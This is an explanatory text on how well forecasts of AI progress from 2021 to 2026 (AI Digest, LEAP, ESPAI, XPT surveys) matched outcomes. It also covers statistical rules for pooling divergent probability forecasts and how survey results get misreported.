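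### A survey about 2025

The most favourable evidence comes from a survey of 421 people who forecast AI progress about a year ahead. The AI Digest, a website that explains AI developments, recruited them mostly through X and its own newsletter. Epoch AI, which analysed the results with the AI Digest and the AI Futures Project, describes the respondents as fairly junior. 73% reported some professional or academic experience in AI, and most of those had five years or less. The respondents were much more convinced than most people that AI would advance quickly. Half expected HLMI by 2030, and 90% by 2040.

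| Measure | Starting value | Median forecast for end of 2025 | Actual |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 24% | 40% | 40.7% |
| RE-Bench (machine learning research; human baseline = 1) | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing real software problems) | 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% |
| OSWorld (simple tasks on a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity competitions) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
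| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans naming computers or technology as the country's top problem | 0.45% | 2% | 0.625% |

The forecast for FrontierMath was almost exactly right, largely because OpenAI announced a much higher score while the survey was still open. The best score was 2% when the survey opened, and OpenAI then announced that its o3 model had reached 24%. According to *How 2025 AI forecasts fared so far*, the median forecast among people who answered before the announcement was already too low by the end of 2024, a year before the forecast date. A survey that closed a few weeks earlier would have produced another large underestimate.

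On Cybench, some respondents ignored the existing trend. Others thought companies would avoid publishing high scores because a model that is good at hacking attracts scrutiny. The revenue forecast was too low partly because the survey's starting figure was out of date. That figure, $4.7 billion, used OpenAI's revenue from August 2024, while Epoch AI puts the true total at the end of that year at about $6.4 billion. Even someone who started from the right figure and expected revenue to triple would have forecast too little, $19.2 billion, because revenue grew almost fivefold.

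The survey also asked how likely OpenAI was to raise its official ratings of how dangerous its models were in four areas. The median forecasts were 60% for cybersecurity, 65% for acting autonomously and 30% for chemical, biological and nuclear threats, and OpenAI raised all three ratings. The average Brier penalty for these three forecasts is 0.26, slightly worse than answering 50% each time. The fourth forecast, on persuasion, has no score because OpenAI removed that category from its framework.

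People who expected HLMI after 2030 made slightly more accurate forecasts than people who expected it by then, but the difference could easily be chance. The two groups did disagree about 2025, with the early group forecasting higher benchmark scores. Epoch AI also cites Ege Erdil, a co-founder of Mechanize, who thinks HLMI is several decades away even though he doesn't expect especially slow progress on benchmarks. He considers high scores less informative about how close HLMI is. The survey could hardly test views like his, since most of the later group expected HLMI in the 2030s.

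### The LEAP panel and Todd's review

LEAP is a better source on what established experts think. Murphy and colleagues had recruited 339 of them by November 2025, choosing people policymakers were likely to consult: highly cited AI scientists, prominent economists, technical staff at leading AI companies and policy specialists. Superforecasters and members of the public answer the same questions. Experts spent a median of 44 minutes on each of the first three surveys, about three times as long as ESPAI takes, and wrote explanations for their forecasts. Forecasts did not differ systematically among the four groups of experts.

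Todd, who joined the panel in August 2025, compared its forecasts with results up to October 2026. The table combines some of his comparisons with the panel's reports.

| Forecast | Who | Forecast value | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath by 2030 | Median expert | 75% | 94% by September 2026 |
| FrontierMath by 2030 | Median member of the public | 50% | 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro (Hard), end of 2030 | Median expert | 33% | 33% soon after the survey closed in December 2025 |
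| Work assisted by AI, end of 2025 | Most forecasters | 4% | 5.7% |
| Revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic, end of 2026 | Superforecasters | $90 billion | $100 billion by July 2026 |

The clearest miss was on FrontierMath. The panel's median expert expected AI to score 75% by 2030, and AI passed that about four years early. Only 23% of experts had a median forecast for 2030 of 90% or more, which Murphy and colleagues call saturation. Todd predicted 32% for the end of 2026, more than most of the panel did, but AI had already reached 40% by the end of 2025.

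The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33% on LiveCodeBench Pro, a set of hard programming problems. The median expert had forecast that score for five years later. But a reader commented that this set had only 15 problems, so 33% means five correct answers. The four best earlier models had each solved one problem, and between them three different ones. With so few problems, a model that solves a third of such problems on average could easily score 20% or 50%. Todd gives a still higher figure of 53% by the end of 2025, so the forecast was almost certainly too low, though a single score can't show by exactly how much.

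The forecast for AI at work missed for a different reason. The panel saw a starting value of 2%, from an early version of an economics paper. A later version gave a range of 1.6% to 6.6%, and Murphy and colleagues now use the midpoint, 4.1%. People who answered 4% therefore expected the share to double, but it rose by only about 40% from the corrected starting value, to 5.7%. Their answer was too low because the starting value they saw was too low, and if anything they overestimated growth.

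Most forecasters, Todd included, correctly expected no large effect on GDP or employment by now. In three of Todd's own formal LEAP forecasts, the outcome fell within his stated interval. The other two predicted much slower progress than occurred. He gives two reasons for his early errors. AI had begun to improve faster after 2024, and he often forecast something halfway between the old trend and the new one. He also thought in percentage points when progress on a benchmark was closer to repeated doubling. If a score doubles every six months, it goes from 2% to 32% in two years. Someone who sees the first rise, from 2% to 4%, and adds two points every six months will expect only 10%.

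### A mathematics problem expected in 2054

The largest miss in Todd's review concerns mathematics. In the December 2024 ESPAI, more than 1,000 AI researchers estimated when AI would solve a long-standing open problem such as a Millennium Prize problem. The median answer was about 2054. According to Todd, AI seems to have solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a Millennium Prize problem about the equations of fluid flow, in September 2026, though formal validation could take several years. By October AI had solved hundreds of other important open problems.

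The typical researcher expected a solution to take about thirty years, and it seems to have taken less than two. A median of 2054 doesn't rule out 2026, because everyone with that median gave earlier years some probability. We can estimate how much from another ESPAI forecast, the one for HLMI in 2023, in which people who named years put the 10% point a quarter of the way to the 50% point. If the forecast here had the same shape, researchers gave a solution a 10% chance of arriving by about 2032, and it seems to have arrived about six years before that.

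LEAP's experts did better, though their question was easier because it also counted problems that AI had "substantially" helped to solve and asked for the probability by 2040. The median expert gave 60%, for a Brier penalty of 0.16 if the solution holds up. Todd had put the chance of a solution by the end of 2027 at 7%, which he calls "woefully off". He had not expected AI to master FrontierMath so quickly, and he had thought there might be a large gap between solving problems with known answers, like those in FrontierMath, and making new discoveries.

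In July 2025, Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, was one of the few people to predict the breakthroughs. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and well-known critic of AI companies, called the forecast "pure fantasy".

### Experts, superforecasters, the public and company leaders

The XPT results support Todd's finding that superforecasters underestimated AI more than experts did. In the benchmark forecasts that Jacob Steinhardt tracked from 2021 to 2023, both groups' initial forecasts were far too low. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* reports that machine learning researchers had improved by the second year, while superforecasters' forecasts were still too low.

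The gap between superforecasters and experts has since closed, and on some questions reversed. In the LEAP survey of April and May 2026, superforecasters expected AI to complete eight-hour software tasks by 2028, two years earlier than experts did, and they also expected AGI slightly earlier than experts did. The survey also repeated a 2025 question about how important AI would be by 2040, on a ten-level scale that puts credit cards at level 7 and the rise of humans at level 10. Among people who took both surveys, the Forecasting Research Institute found that the average answer rose from 7.50 to 7.89 for superforecasters, from 7.86 to 8.06 for experts and from 7.18 to 7.25 for the public. The superforecasters' average rose about twice as much as the experts', so a ranking of the groups based on their 2022 or 2025 forecasts may no longer hold.

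Company leaders' forecasts are the hardest to compare with the others. Leaders rarely state probabilities, they choose which predictions to make in public, and they have a commercial interest in optimism. Todd's rule of thumb is that what they expected in six months took between six and 18 months. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) found a worse record for well-known public predictions, not all from company leaders. Of the five it had graded by September 2026, only the prediction of a Mathematical Olympiad gold medal came true. The failures included Elon Musk's forecast that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025 and Anthropic chief executive Dario Amodei's that it would write 90% of code by then.

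The two verdicts conflict less than they seem to. The Ledger collects the "loudest" predictions, which are probably more extreme than most, and marks a prediction wrong if it hasn't come true by its deadline. Todd considers a prediction that comes true ten months late nearly right. People who plan around these forecasts usually care about the size of the error, so a forecast that is a year too early is much better for them than one that is thirty years too late.

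Forecasts can also be moderately too fast. AI 2027, a detailed scenario that the AI Futures Project published in April 2025, has AI take over AI research during 2027. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) compared the actual pace of progress with the scenario's. A measure that took twelve months to rise as far as it did in six months of the scenario had a pace of 50%. They estimated an overall pace of about 65%. Averaging over individual predictions instead of categories gives 75%, and taking the median gives 84%. The scenario was too slow on revenue. It had the largest AI company earning $38 billion a year in September 2026, while Todd puts Anthropic at about $65 billion a year at that point.

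### Many misses in the same direction

A long list of underestimates is stronger evidence that forecasters are badly calibrated if the misses are separate mistakes than if they share a cause.

Each figure in the four XPT results can be read as the chance a group gave to progress at least as fast as what happened. For a perfectly calibrated forecaster, this chance is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0% and 100%, and it averages 50% over many questions. The superforecasters' four figures averaged 9.7% and added up to 0.389. If the questions were independent, a perfectly calibrated forecaster would have a total that low with probability 0.389⁴ / 24, or about 1 in 1,000. For the experts' total of 0.985, the probability would be about 1 in 25.

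But the questions weren't independent, because better training methods and more computing power raise scores on mathematics, exams and reading together. In the extreme case, all four results reflect the single fact that AI improved faster than expected, and the four figures amount to one figure of about 10%. A calibrated forecaster would get a figure that low about once in ten tries. The probability that a calibrated forecaster would get these four results is therefore somewhere between 1 in 10 and 1 in 1,000, and adding more AI benchmarks from the same three years wouldn't narrow that range much.

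The evidence for a bias is still good, because underestimates turned up among Steinhardt's forecasters, the XPT's participants and LEAP's experts, who made their forecasts at different times and could each have overestimated instead. This shows which way forecasters leaned from 2021 to 2026. It is much weaker evidence about their calibration, because measuring that requires many outcomes that don't all depend on the pace of AI.

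The direction of the errors can also change. The AI Digest's respondents overestimated scores on SWE-bench Verified and public concern about technology, and the XPT's forecasters overestimated progress in climate technology. Moving every AI date earlier to correct for past misses will improve forecasts if progress stays fast, but will make them all too early if it slows.

### How quickly the answers go out of date

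One question in LEAP's 2026 survey, about AI models' "time horizons", was nearly out of date before the survey closed. METR, an organisation that tests AI models, defines a model's time horizon as the length of software task, in hours of work for a human expert, that the model completes 80% of the time. When the survey opened on 20 April, the record was 1.5 hours. The median forecasts for the end of the year were 3.4 hours among experts, 3.5 among superforecasters and 3 among the public. On 8 May, three days before the survey closed, METR published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model. That was already above the public's forecast for December and less than half an hour below the other two.

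The experts' answers also imply a sudden slowdown. They expected the time horizon to more than double in the last eight months of 2026, from 1.5 to 3.4 hours. Reaching eight hours would take only slightly more than another doubling, yet their median date for it was 2030. These are medians from two questions, so few individuals may have held exactly this view. Still, people often seem to expect the recent trend to continue for the next few months and then revert to an older, slower one.

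Full-time AI forecasters have had the same trouble. The AI Futures Project's *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (August 2026) included a simple model of when AI would fully automate coding. Let u be the factor by which AI speeds up coding (u = 2 means twice as fast). The model assumes that u − 1 grows exponentially. Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the forecasters, estimated that u was then 2, after considering evidence that ranged from 1.04, which he regarded as roughly a lower bound, to 4 in an internal Anthropic survey. Across that range, u − 1 goes from 0.04 to 3, a 75-fold difference, or a little over six doublings. If u − 1 doubled every six months, uncertainty about its present value alone would move the forecast date by about three years.

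Less than three months later, the group revised its forecasts sharply. METR had estimated that Anthropic was making AI progress about twice as fast as in the past, and had guessed that AI caused most of the increase. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculated that AI was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7. In the most aggressive of their August forecasts, a speed-up that large by November had less than a 4% chance.

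Their main milestone is a "superhuman AI researcher", roughly the point at which a company would do better with only AI researchers than with the best human researchers and no AI. In August Kokotajlo, whose forecasts were the earliest in the group, gave a 50% chance of this before 2029. By 10 November every member of the group thought it would probably happen in 2027, unless companies or governments deliberately slowed AI down. In February Lifland and Kokotajlo had found that progress was well behind their AI 2027 scenario, but now the speed-up from AI was five months ahead of it. Both findings can be correct, because the February comparison mostly used other measures.

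The November forecast may also need revising soon. METR would not have been surprised by an overall speed-up of anything from 1.3 to 3 times, and Lifland and colleagues had not yet worked out why their model had failed. They published quickly because they considered the subject urgent, and warned that their modelling might contain errors.

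## Methods of combining divergent forecasts

When people give different probabilities for the same milestone, getting a single figure requires a rule for combining them. The choice of rule matters little if the forecasts are close, but forecasts of AI milestones often differ so widely that one rule gives a probability several times as high as another.

### Three pooling rules

Suppose five students put the chance of HLMI by 2040 at 1%, 2%, 5%, 60% and 90%. The mean is the sum of the probabilities divided by the number of forecasters:

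(p₁ + p₂ + … + pₙ) / n = 158% / 5 = 31.6%.

The median is the middle answer, 5%. The third common rule, the geometric mean of odds, first turns each probability p into odds, p / (1 − p), so that 60% becomes 0.6 / 0.4 = 1.5. It then multiplies the n odds together, takes the nth root, and turns the result o back into a probability:

o = [p₁/(1 − p₁) × … × pₙ/(1 − pₙ)]^(1/n), pooled probability = o / (1 + o).

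The students' odds are 0.0101, 0.0204, 0.0526, 1.5 and 9. Their product is 0.000146, and its fifth root is 0.171, which gives a pooled probability of 0.171 / 1.171, or 14.6%. The class's combined forecast for HLMI by 2040 is therefore about 32% using the mean, 5% using the median, or 15% using the geometric mean of odds.

The table shows what happens if the most sceptical or the most confident student gives a more extreme answer.

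| Answers | Mean | Median | Geometric mean of odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1%, 2%, 5%, 60%, 90% | 31.6% | 5% | 14.6% |
| 0.01% instead of 1% | 31.4% | 5% | 6.4% |
| 0% instead of 1% | 31.4% | 5% | 0% |
| 100% instead of 90% | 33.6% | 5% | 100% |
| Both 0% and 100% | 33.4% | 5% | undefined |

A single 0% makes the whole product zero, regardless of the other forecasts. Adamczewski therefore could not use this rule on the 2023 ESPAI, where many respondents had typed 0% or 100% and, in nearly every year, many of the fitted curves were indistinguishable from one or the other. The way computers store numbers would also have biased the result, because they can represent a probability of one in a billion billion but round one minus that probability to exactly 1.

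One way to address the problem is to winsorise the answers, which means replacing the most extreme values with less extreme ones. Raising every answer below 10% to 10% and lowering every answer above 90% to 90% increases the students' geometric mean of odds from 15% to 31%, almost the same as the ordinary mean. Adamczewski found much the same for HLMI and FAOL. Using the ordinary mean is therefore roughly like distrusting every answer below 10% or above 90%, which he considers a lot of distrust for a survey whose questions include probabilities of 10% and 90%. He does not recommend winsorising for a headline figure, because the choice of limit is subjective and greatly changes the result.

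How to combine forecasts depends on why the forecasters disagree. *Average probabilities, not log odds* considers two experts who give 1% and 10%, and a reader who can't tell which to trust. If one of them is right and each is equally likely to be, the probability is the arithmetic mean, ½ × 1% + ½ × 10% = 5.5%. The geometric mean of odds gives 3.2%.

An advantage of the geometric mean of the odds over the ordinary mean is that it gives the same result whether the experts update on new evidence before or after their forecasts are pooled. Suppose a research result multiplies both experts' odds by ten, raising their probabilities from 1% and 10% to 9.2% and 52.6%. The geometric mean gives 25% in either order. The ordinary mean gives 31% if the experts update first and 37% if the reader pools first.

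The geometric mean is also much more sensitive to small probabilities. If the lower expert had given 0.1% instead of 1%, the geometric mean would have fallen from 3.2% to 1.0%, and the mean only from 5.5% to 5.05%. This sensitivity is an advantage if the expert has good grounds for choosing 0.1% over 1%, but it is a reason to avoid the geometric mean in a class where some students type 0.1% to mean "very unlikely".

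### Averaging probabilities or averaging years

Timeline surveys have whole curves to pool, and there are two directions in which to average them. Vertical averaging takes a year and averages the probabilities that people give for it. Horizontal averaging takes a probability and averages the years in which people's curves reach it. If Fᵢ(t) is person i's probability for year t, and Yᵢ(p) is the year in which that person's curve reaches p, then

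vertical: F(t) = [F₁(t) + … + Fₙ(t)] / n,

horizontal: Y(p) = [Y₁(p) + … + Yₙ(p)] / n.

Vertical and horizontal averaging can produce very different results. In *Angular Combining of Forecasts of Probability Distributions*, Taylor and Meng (2023) show two bell curves whose vertical average has two peaks and whose horizontal average has a single peak between those two. Suppose Anna is certain that a milestone will arrive between 2030 and 2040, Ben is certain it will arrive between 2060 and 2090, and each spreads their probability evenly over those years.

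| | 10% year | 50% year | 90% year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anna | 2031 | 2035 | 2039 |
| Ben | 2063 | 2075 | 2087 |
| Vertical average | 2032 | any year from 2040 to 2060 | 2084 |
| Horizontal average | 2047 | 2055 | 2063 |

The horizontal average gives a 75% chance that the milestone will arrive between 2045 and 2060, a period in which Anna and Ben both think it can't. This average would be just as narrow if Ben's dates were a century later. Cooke (2022), in *Averaging quantiles, variance shrinkage, and overconfidence*, proves in general that the width of a horizontal average doesn't depend on how far apart the experts are. The variance of a vertical average is the average of the individual variances plus the variance of the individual means, so disagreement makes the pooled forecast wider.

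Some researchers still make a serious case for horizontal averaging, which averages the years at which forecasters' curves reach a given probability (their quantiles). In *Is It Better to Average Probabilities or Quantiles?*, Lichtendahl and colleagues (2013) showed that both averages have the same mean and that the quantile average is always sharper. The quantile average was also more accurate on professional economists' forecasts of growth and inflation, both when the vertical average, which averages probabilities, was too wide and when it was too narrow.

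Cooke found the opposite in 49 studies with 530 experts. Besides answering the studies' main questions, the experts had given distributions for 580 quantities in their fields whose true values were known. Cooke tested whether the true values fell in each part of the pooled distributions about as often as they should. At the 5% level, the test rejected the horizontal average in 28 of the 49 studies and the vertical average in only two, which is about what chance would produce. Only 26% of the experts passed the test individually. Averaging overconfident people's quantiles gives a forecast about as overconfident as they are, whereas averaging their probabilities widens the forecast when they disagree.

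Studies of other subjects give mixed results. Taylor and Meng cite some work on electricity prices that favours vertical averaging and some that favours horizontal, and a study of wave heights in which the two did about equally well. They propose averaging along a sloping line between the vertical and the horizontal, using the slope that would have scored best on past forecasts. Nobody can choose a slope that way for HLMI. Vertical averaging is the safer choice for AI timelines because experts differ by decades and people's intervals are usually too narrow. In these respects, AI timelines resemble Cooke's studies more than routine economic forecasts.

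Answers given in years are also hard to average because they have no upper limit. In the 2023 ESPAI, a few enormous answers raised the mean wait for a 50% chance of FAOL to about 784,000 years, although the median was 70 and the 85th percentile only 200. If about half of the 774 people who answered the FAOL question had to name years, their answers added up to some 300 million years, and one person could have supplied nearly all of that. The HLMI question had a smaller gap, with a median of 20 years and a mean of about 1,300. Means and medians were much closer among respondents who gave probabilities for fixed numbers of years, because probabilities can't exceed 100%. For FAOL within 50 years, the mean was 25% and the median 10%.

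### Why the median gives one curve

Taking the median probability for each year gives the same curve as taking the median year for each probability. Suppose eleven students have each drawn a timeline curve. If the median probability for 2050 is at least 30%, then at least six students give 2050 a probability of 30% or more. Because their curves never fall, those six reach 30% by 2050, so the median of the class's 30% years is 2050 or earlier. The converse follows by the same reasoning, and both hold for any year and any probability.

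Adamczewski suspected that this was a theorem but had not found a proof. Hora and colleagues had already shown it, under certain conditions, in *Median Aggregation of Distribution Functions* (2013). The match can fail when the number of forecasters is even, because the usual median is then the average of the two middle answers. With only Anna and Ben, the median is the mean, so the two directions disagree as before. Always taking the lower of the two middle probabilities and the later of the two middle years restores the match.

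The median curve may not match any one student's forecast, because the student with the median answer for 2035 may not have the median answer for 2070.

### What mattered in the 2023 ESPAI

Before pooling whole curves, an analyst has to construct each one from three answers. The raw answers are enough for a question such as the chance of FAOL within 20 years. But half of the ESPAI respondents gave probabilities and half gave years, and each round of the survey asks about different calendar years, so comparing or combining the answers requires a probability for every year.

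A gamma curve generally can't pass through all three points. The earlier analyses chose the curve that minimised the squared differences between the respondent's probabilities and the fitted ones. That measure treats a five-percentage-point error the same at 50% and at 99%, although moving from 99% to 94% makes failure six times as likely. Adamczewski found that when the curve couldn't fit all three points, it often matched two and fitted the third poorly, and the third was always the 10% or the 90% point. In the worst example, the fitted odds were 777 times those the respondent had given. More than 15% of the fits were extremely poor.

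He tried two ways to improve the fits. Choosing the gamma curve by log loss, which penalises errors near 0% and 100% much more heavily, prevented fits that missed one of the three points by a wide margin. Using curves that join the three points smoothly removed the error at those points. Neither change made much difference to the pooled forecast, and nor did other standard families of curves. He does not fully understand why, but it may be because most of the original fits were acceptable.

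The pooling rule had a much larger effect. The table compares his preferred forecast with the earlier method, which takes the mean of the probabilities in each year.

| Milestone | Curves | Pooling | 20% year | 50% year | 80% year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HLMI | gamma | mean | 2031 | 2047 | 2110 |
| FAOL | gamma | mean | 2051 | 2110 | 2843 |
| Both together | exact fit | median | 2048 | 2073 | 2103 |

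The published 50% year for FAOL was 2116. In the last row, Adamczewski treats HLMI and FAOL as two wordings of the same question and gives them equal weight, which accounts for much of the difference in the 50% year. Equal weighting can't explain the 80% year of 2103, because a mean of the other two curves would have to fall between them, and 2103 is earlier than the 80% years of both. The fitting has little effect, so the pooling rule must be responsible for the earlier 80% year.

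The mean and the median differ in the same way for every milestone he examined. In the early years most people give a very low probability, and a few high ones pull the mean above the median. Decades later most people are nearly certain, and a few sceptics pull the mean below the median. For FAOL, the mean stays below 80% until 2843 because of them. The median does not depend on how extreme these minorities are, so it starts lower, ends higher and makes the group look surer about the date.

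Adamczewski has "very low" confidence that the median is better than the mean, though the choice changes the numbers a lot. He picked the median because it gives the same answer in both directions, which is convenient but doesn't make it more accurate. He has high confidence that using exact curves is an improvement, but they change almost nothing.

### Pushing an average towards 0 or 1

Ranjan and Gneiting (2010) prove in *Combining probability forecasts* that any weighted average of two or more different calibrated forecasts is uncalibrated and not sharp enough.

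Averaging forecasts based on separate evidence can give an overly cautious result, because the average doesn't reflect the combined strength of that evidence. For example, if an event happens half the time, two forecasters might each get a separate clue that points the right way 80% of the time. Each forecasts 80% or 20%, depending on the clue, and is perfectly calibrated. When both say 80%, their average is also 80%. But with both clues pointing the same way, the odds are 4 × 4 = 16 to 1, and the event happens 94% of the time.

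The standard correction is to extremise, or push the average closer to 0 or 1. Baron, Mellers and colleagues (2014), in *Two Reasons to Make Aggregated Probability Forecasts More Extreme*, use the formula

t(p) = pᵃ / [pᵃ + (1 − p)ᵃ],

which raises the odds to the power a. With a = 1 nothing changes, and with a = 2 an average of 80% becomes 94%, exactly right for the two forecasters with separate clues.

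The first of their two reasons is that errors near the ends of the scale are lopsided. If the best possible forecast is 99%, a careless forecaster can go only one point too high but 99 points too low, so the mean ends up below 99%. This doesn't affect the median. The second reason is that people who know they have seen only part of the evidence sensibly keep their forecasts closer to 50%. The group has seen more of the evidence than any of its members, so both the mean and the median end up too close to 50%.

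Baron and colleagues tested this on 80 two-option questions from the first year of the Good Judgment Project, grouping forecasters by their self-rated expertise on each question. The scores are Brier scores.

| Forecasters | Pooling | Best a | Score without extremising | Score with best a |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| More expert | Mean | 2.43 | 0.187 | 0.148 |
| More expert | Median | 1.78 | 0.176 | 0.160 |
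| Less expert | Mean | 3.08 | 0.196 | 0.139 |
| Less expert | Median | 2.34 | 0.184 | 0.153 |

The pattern fits both reasons. The median needs less correction than the mean, and so do forecasts from people who think they know more and therefore hold back less. But the team chose each value of a to get the best score on these same questions, which makes the method look better than it is. They also left out a question they considered misleading, on which the average was on the wrong side of 50%, and extremising does the most harm on such questions.

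Satopää, Baron and colleagues (2014), in *Combining multiple probability predictions using a simple logit model*, provide further support. Their method, which also has a single adjustable number, in effect extremises the geometric mean of odds. It beat several widely used alternatives on 69 geopolitical events forecast by more than 1,300 experts. The choice of power matters a great deal, since a pooled forecast of 80% becomes 89% with a power of 1.5 and 98% with a power of 3. *Principled extremizing of aggregated forecasts* cites this freedom of choice as a reason for scepticism. *Combining Probability Forecasts and Understanding Probability Extremizing through Information Diversity* (2015) objects that the usual procedure starts with an average based on an unrealistic model of how people forecast, then patches the result.

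*Skew-Adjusted Extremized-Mean* (2016) explains that the correction should move the forecast away from the probability people would have started with before seeing any evidence, which isn't always towards the nearer end of the scale. Suppose that starting point is 5%, and two forecasters with separate clues both say 20%. Each clue has multiplied the odds by 4.75, so the two together raise the probability to 54%. The formula with a = 2 would instead lower the 20% forecast to 6%. Past frequencies suggest a starting point for elections or wars, but there is no obvious one for HLMI by 2040.

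Extremising also fails when forecasters share their evidence or their mistakes. If the two forecasters had seen the same clue, 80% would have been the right answer and 94% far too confident. *Forecast combinations* (2022), a review, reports that a plain average can stay overconfident if the experts are overconfident and too alike. Baron and colleagues later found data where the best value of *a* was below 1, which pulls the average towards 50%.

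AI forecasters read the same papers and watch the same benchmarks, and between 2021 and 2026 most of them erred in the same direction. Raising the odds to the power a = 2.5 would have reduced the XPT superforecasters' 2.3% forecast for AI's gold-medal result at the Mathematical Olympiad to less than 0.01%.

On a timeline curve, extremising leaves the 50% year alone and pulls the other years towards it. With a = 2, the 80% interval of the imaginary respondent from the first section, who gave 5, 20 and 50 years for a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of HLMI, would narrow to about 11 to 39 years. The change depends entirely on the value of a, which nobody can estimate without outcomes. *Combining and Extremizing Real-Valued Forecasts* (2015) extends the idea to forecasts of quantities, which have no obvious extreme to move towards, and finds that it can help there too. For distant AI milestones, though,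 a correction taken from one-year political questions is more likely to add false confidence than accuracy.

### Weights for past accuracy

An organiser can give better forecasters more weight. The weighted mean is w₁p₁ + … + wₙpₙ, with weights that add up to 1. If the students who said 60% and 90% had the best records and counted double, the class's forecast would rise from 32% to 44%.

Cooke's method weights experts by their statistical accuracy and the narrowness of their distributions on questions from their own field with known answers. On a score that combines the two, it beat equal weights and quantile averaging in 40 of the 49 studies. However, the same questions were used to set the weights and score the results, which biases the comparison in its favour.

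Past accuracy is a weaker guide when the test uses new questions. In forecasting tournament data analysed in *Measuring Judgment Quality in Natural-Language Explanations* (2026), a person's accuracy in one season had a correlation of only 0.12 to 0.14 with the accuracy of their individual forecasts in the next. A low correlation is expected because single forecasts depend heavily on luck, but it means that a short record is a poor guide to whom to trust on a particular question. *An Empirical Comparison of Algorithms for Aggregating Expert Predictions* (2012) used predictions of American football games from an online contest. Even with new results every week, the simple average was competitive with methods that kept adjusting the weights, though one algorithm beat it fairly consistently by small margins.

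Weighting forecasters by accuracy requires known outcomes, and for AI nearly all of these come from a few years of fast progress. The weights would therefore favour people who expected fast progress, whether they had good reasons or were generally enthusiastic about AI. In the XPT, short-run accuracy had almost no correlation with people's estimates of the risks by 2100, so weighting would have changed the combined estimates little, and its benefit would be impossible to check for decades.

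*Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* describes Full Accuracy Scoring, a partial remedy proposed in 2023. Forecasters get ordinary scores on settled questions and scores based on other people's answers on unsettled ones. The review describes the method as promising for long-term forecasts. But the second kind of score would reduce the weight given to anyone who is right when the rest of the group is wrong.

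### Answers that are more popular than expected

People who know more than the majority can also be found without past records. Prelec, Seung and McCoy (2017), in *A solution to the single-question crowd wisdom problem*, ask everyone for their own answer and for the share of people they think will give each answer. The "surprisingly popular" answer is the one that gets more votes than people predicted.

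Prelec and colleagues give the example of whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania. Most people wrongly say yes, because it is a large and famous city, and they expect nearly everyone to agree. Those who know that the capital is Harrisburg say no, and they expect to be outnumbered. The average prediction for "yes" is therefore higher than its actual share of the vote, which makes "no", the correct answer, surprisingly popular. Asking people how confident they are doesn't help, because both sides are about equally sure. Prelec and colleagues prove that no method based on votes and confidence alone can always find the right answer, since two questions with opposite answers can produce identical votes and confidence.

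They tried the method on 490 items, including state capitals, general knowledge, photographs of skin lesions that dermatologists judged as benign or malignant, and the prices of artworks. The method made 21% fewer errors than majority voting overall. The reduction was 48% for state capitals but only 14% for general knowledge, where people mostly predicted that answers would split fairly evenly.

A class could apply this method to the question of whether HLMI will arrive by 2040. If 35% of students say yes, but students predicted on average that 25% would, "yes" is surprisingly popular. But the method works when a minority has information that settles the question, as the people who remembered Harrisburg did, and nobody has such information about when HLMI will arrive. Prelec and colleagues acknowledge that the best answer on the available evidence can still be wrong if that evidence is incomplete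 or misleading. *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* also notes as a limitation that the original tests used votes instead of probabilities. The tests therefore don't show how to pool timeline curves.

Another obstacle is that AI researchers are poor judges of each other's opinions. In the survey on subjective experience in AI, people's guesses about the group medians tended to be too early, which would make later dates look surprisingly popular simply because respondents had misjudged their colleagues. Those guesses also depended on the form of the question, so the method could favour different dates for different wordings.

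### Groups split into camps

The five students form two groups, three who think HLMI by 2040 very unlikely and two who think it likely. No student's answer is within 25 points of the mean of 32%, or within nine points of the geometric mean of 15%. The median of 5% is one student's opinion, but it doesn't show that two students disagree. It is also sensitive to who is polled. If a classmate who thinks 60% replaced the student who said 5%, the median would jump from 5% to 60%, while the mean would rise only from 32% to 43%.

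The ESPAI answers on FAOL split in the same way. When Adamczewski plotted the probabilities on respondents' curves for 2080 and 2100, he found one large cluster near 0% and another near 100%. The mean curve reaches 50% in 2110, but few respondents thought the chances were close to even. The HLMI answers did not split as clearly, but they still varied widely. In Adamczewski's combined forecast for 2048, the median was 20%, and the middle half of the answers ranged from 1% to 60%. Some of that spread comes from pooling answers to different forms of the question.

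Cooke notes that some researchers argue against combining experts' distributions unless a policy decision requires it. When one does, the mean of the probabilities has a clear meaning. A school deciding whether to pay for a course that will be worthless if HLMI arrives by 2040 could reasonably use the mean, 32%, if it thinks each of the five students is equally likely to be right. For almost any other purpose, it is more useful to report that three students gave 5% or less and two gave 60% or more. The next step is to ask each group what it expects to happen in the next year or two that the other group does not.

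## How survey results are summarised and misreported

Most people who hear about an AI timeline survey read only a sentence about it in another paper, a blog post or a news story, without seeing the questionnaire. A summary that short has to leave out almost everything. Some omissions favour one side, as when Etzioni merged "more than 25 years" with "never". Researchers who run the surveys have also misdescribed their own results.

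### Citing only the earlier date

The 2023 ESPAI produced two forecasts, 2047 for HLMI and 2116 for FAOL. Adamczewski checked the first 20 articles that Google Scholar listed as citing the survey paper. Of the seven that reported at least one of these forecasts, six gave only the one for HLMI and one gave both.

Seven articles are a small sample, and Google Scholar doesn't list articles at random. Still, if each of those six articles had been equally likely to report either figure, the chance of all six reporting HLMI would have been about 1 in 64. Three of the six are about catastrophic or existential risk, where an early date makes the subject look more urgent. The others are about law, psychology and language models, so urgency can't be the whole explanation. HLMI may be easier to describe in one sentence.

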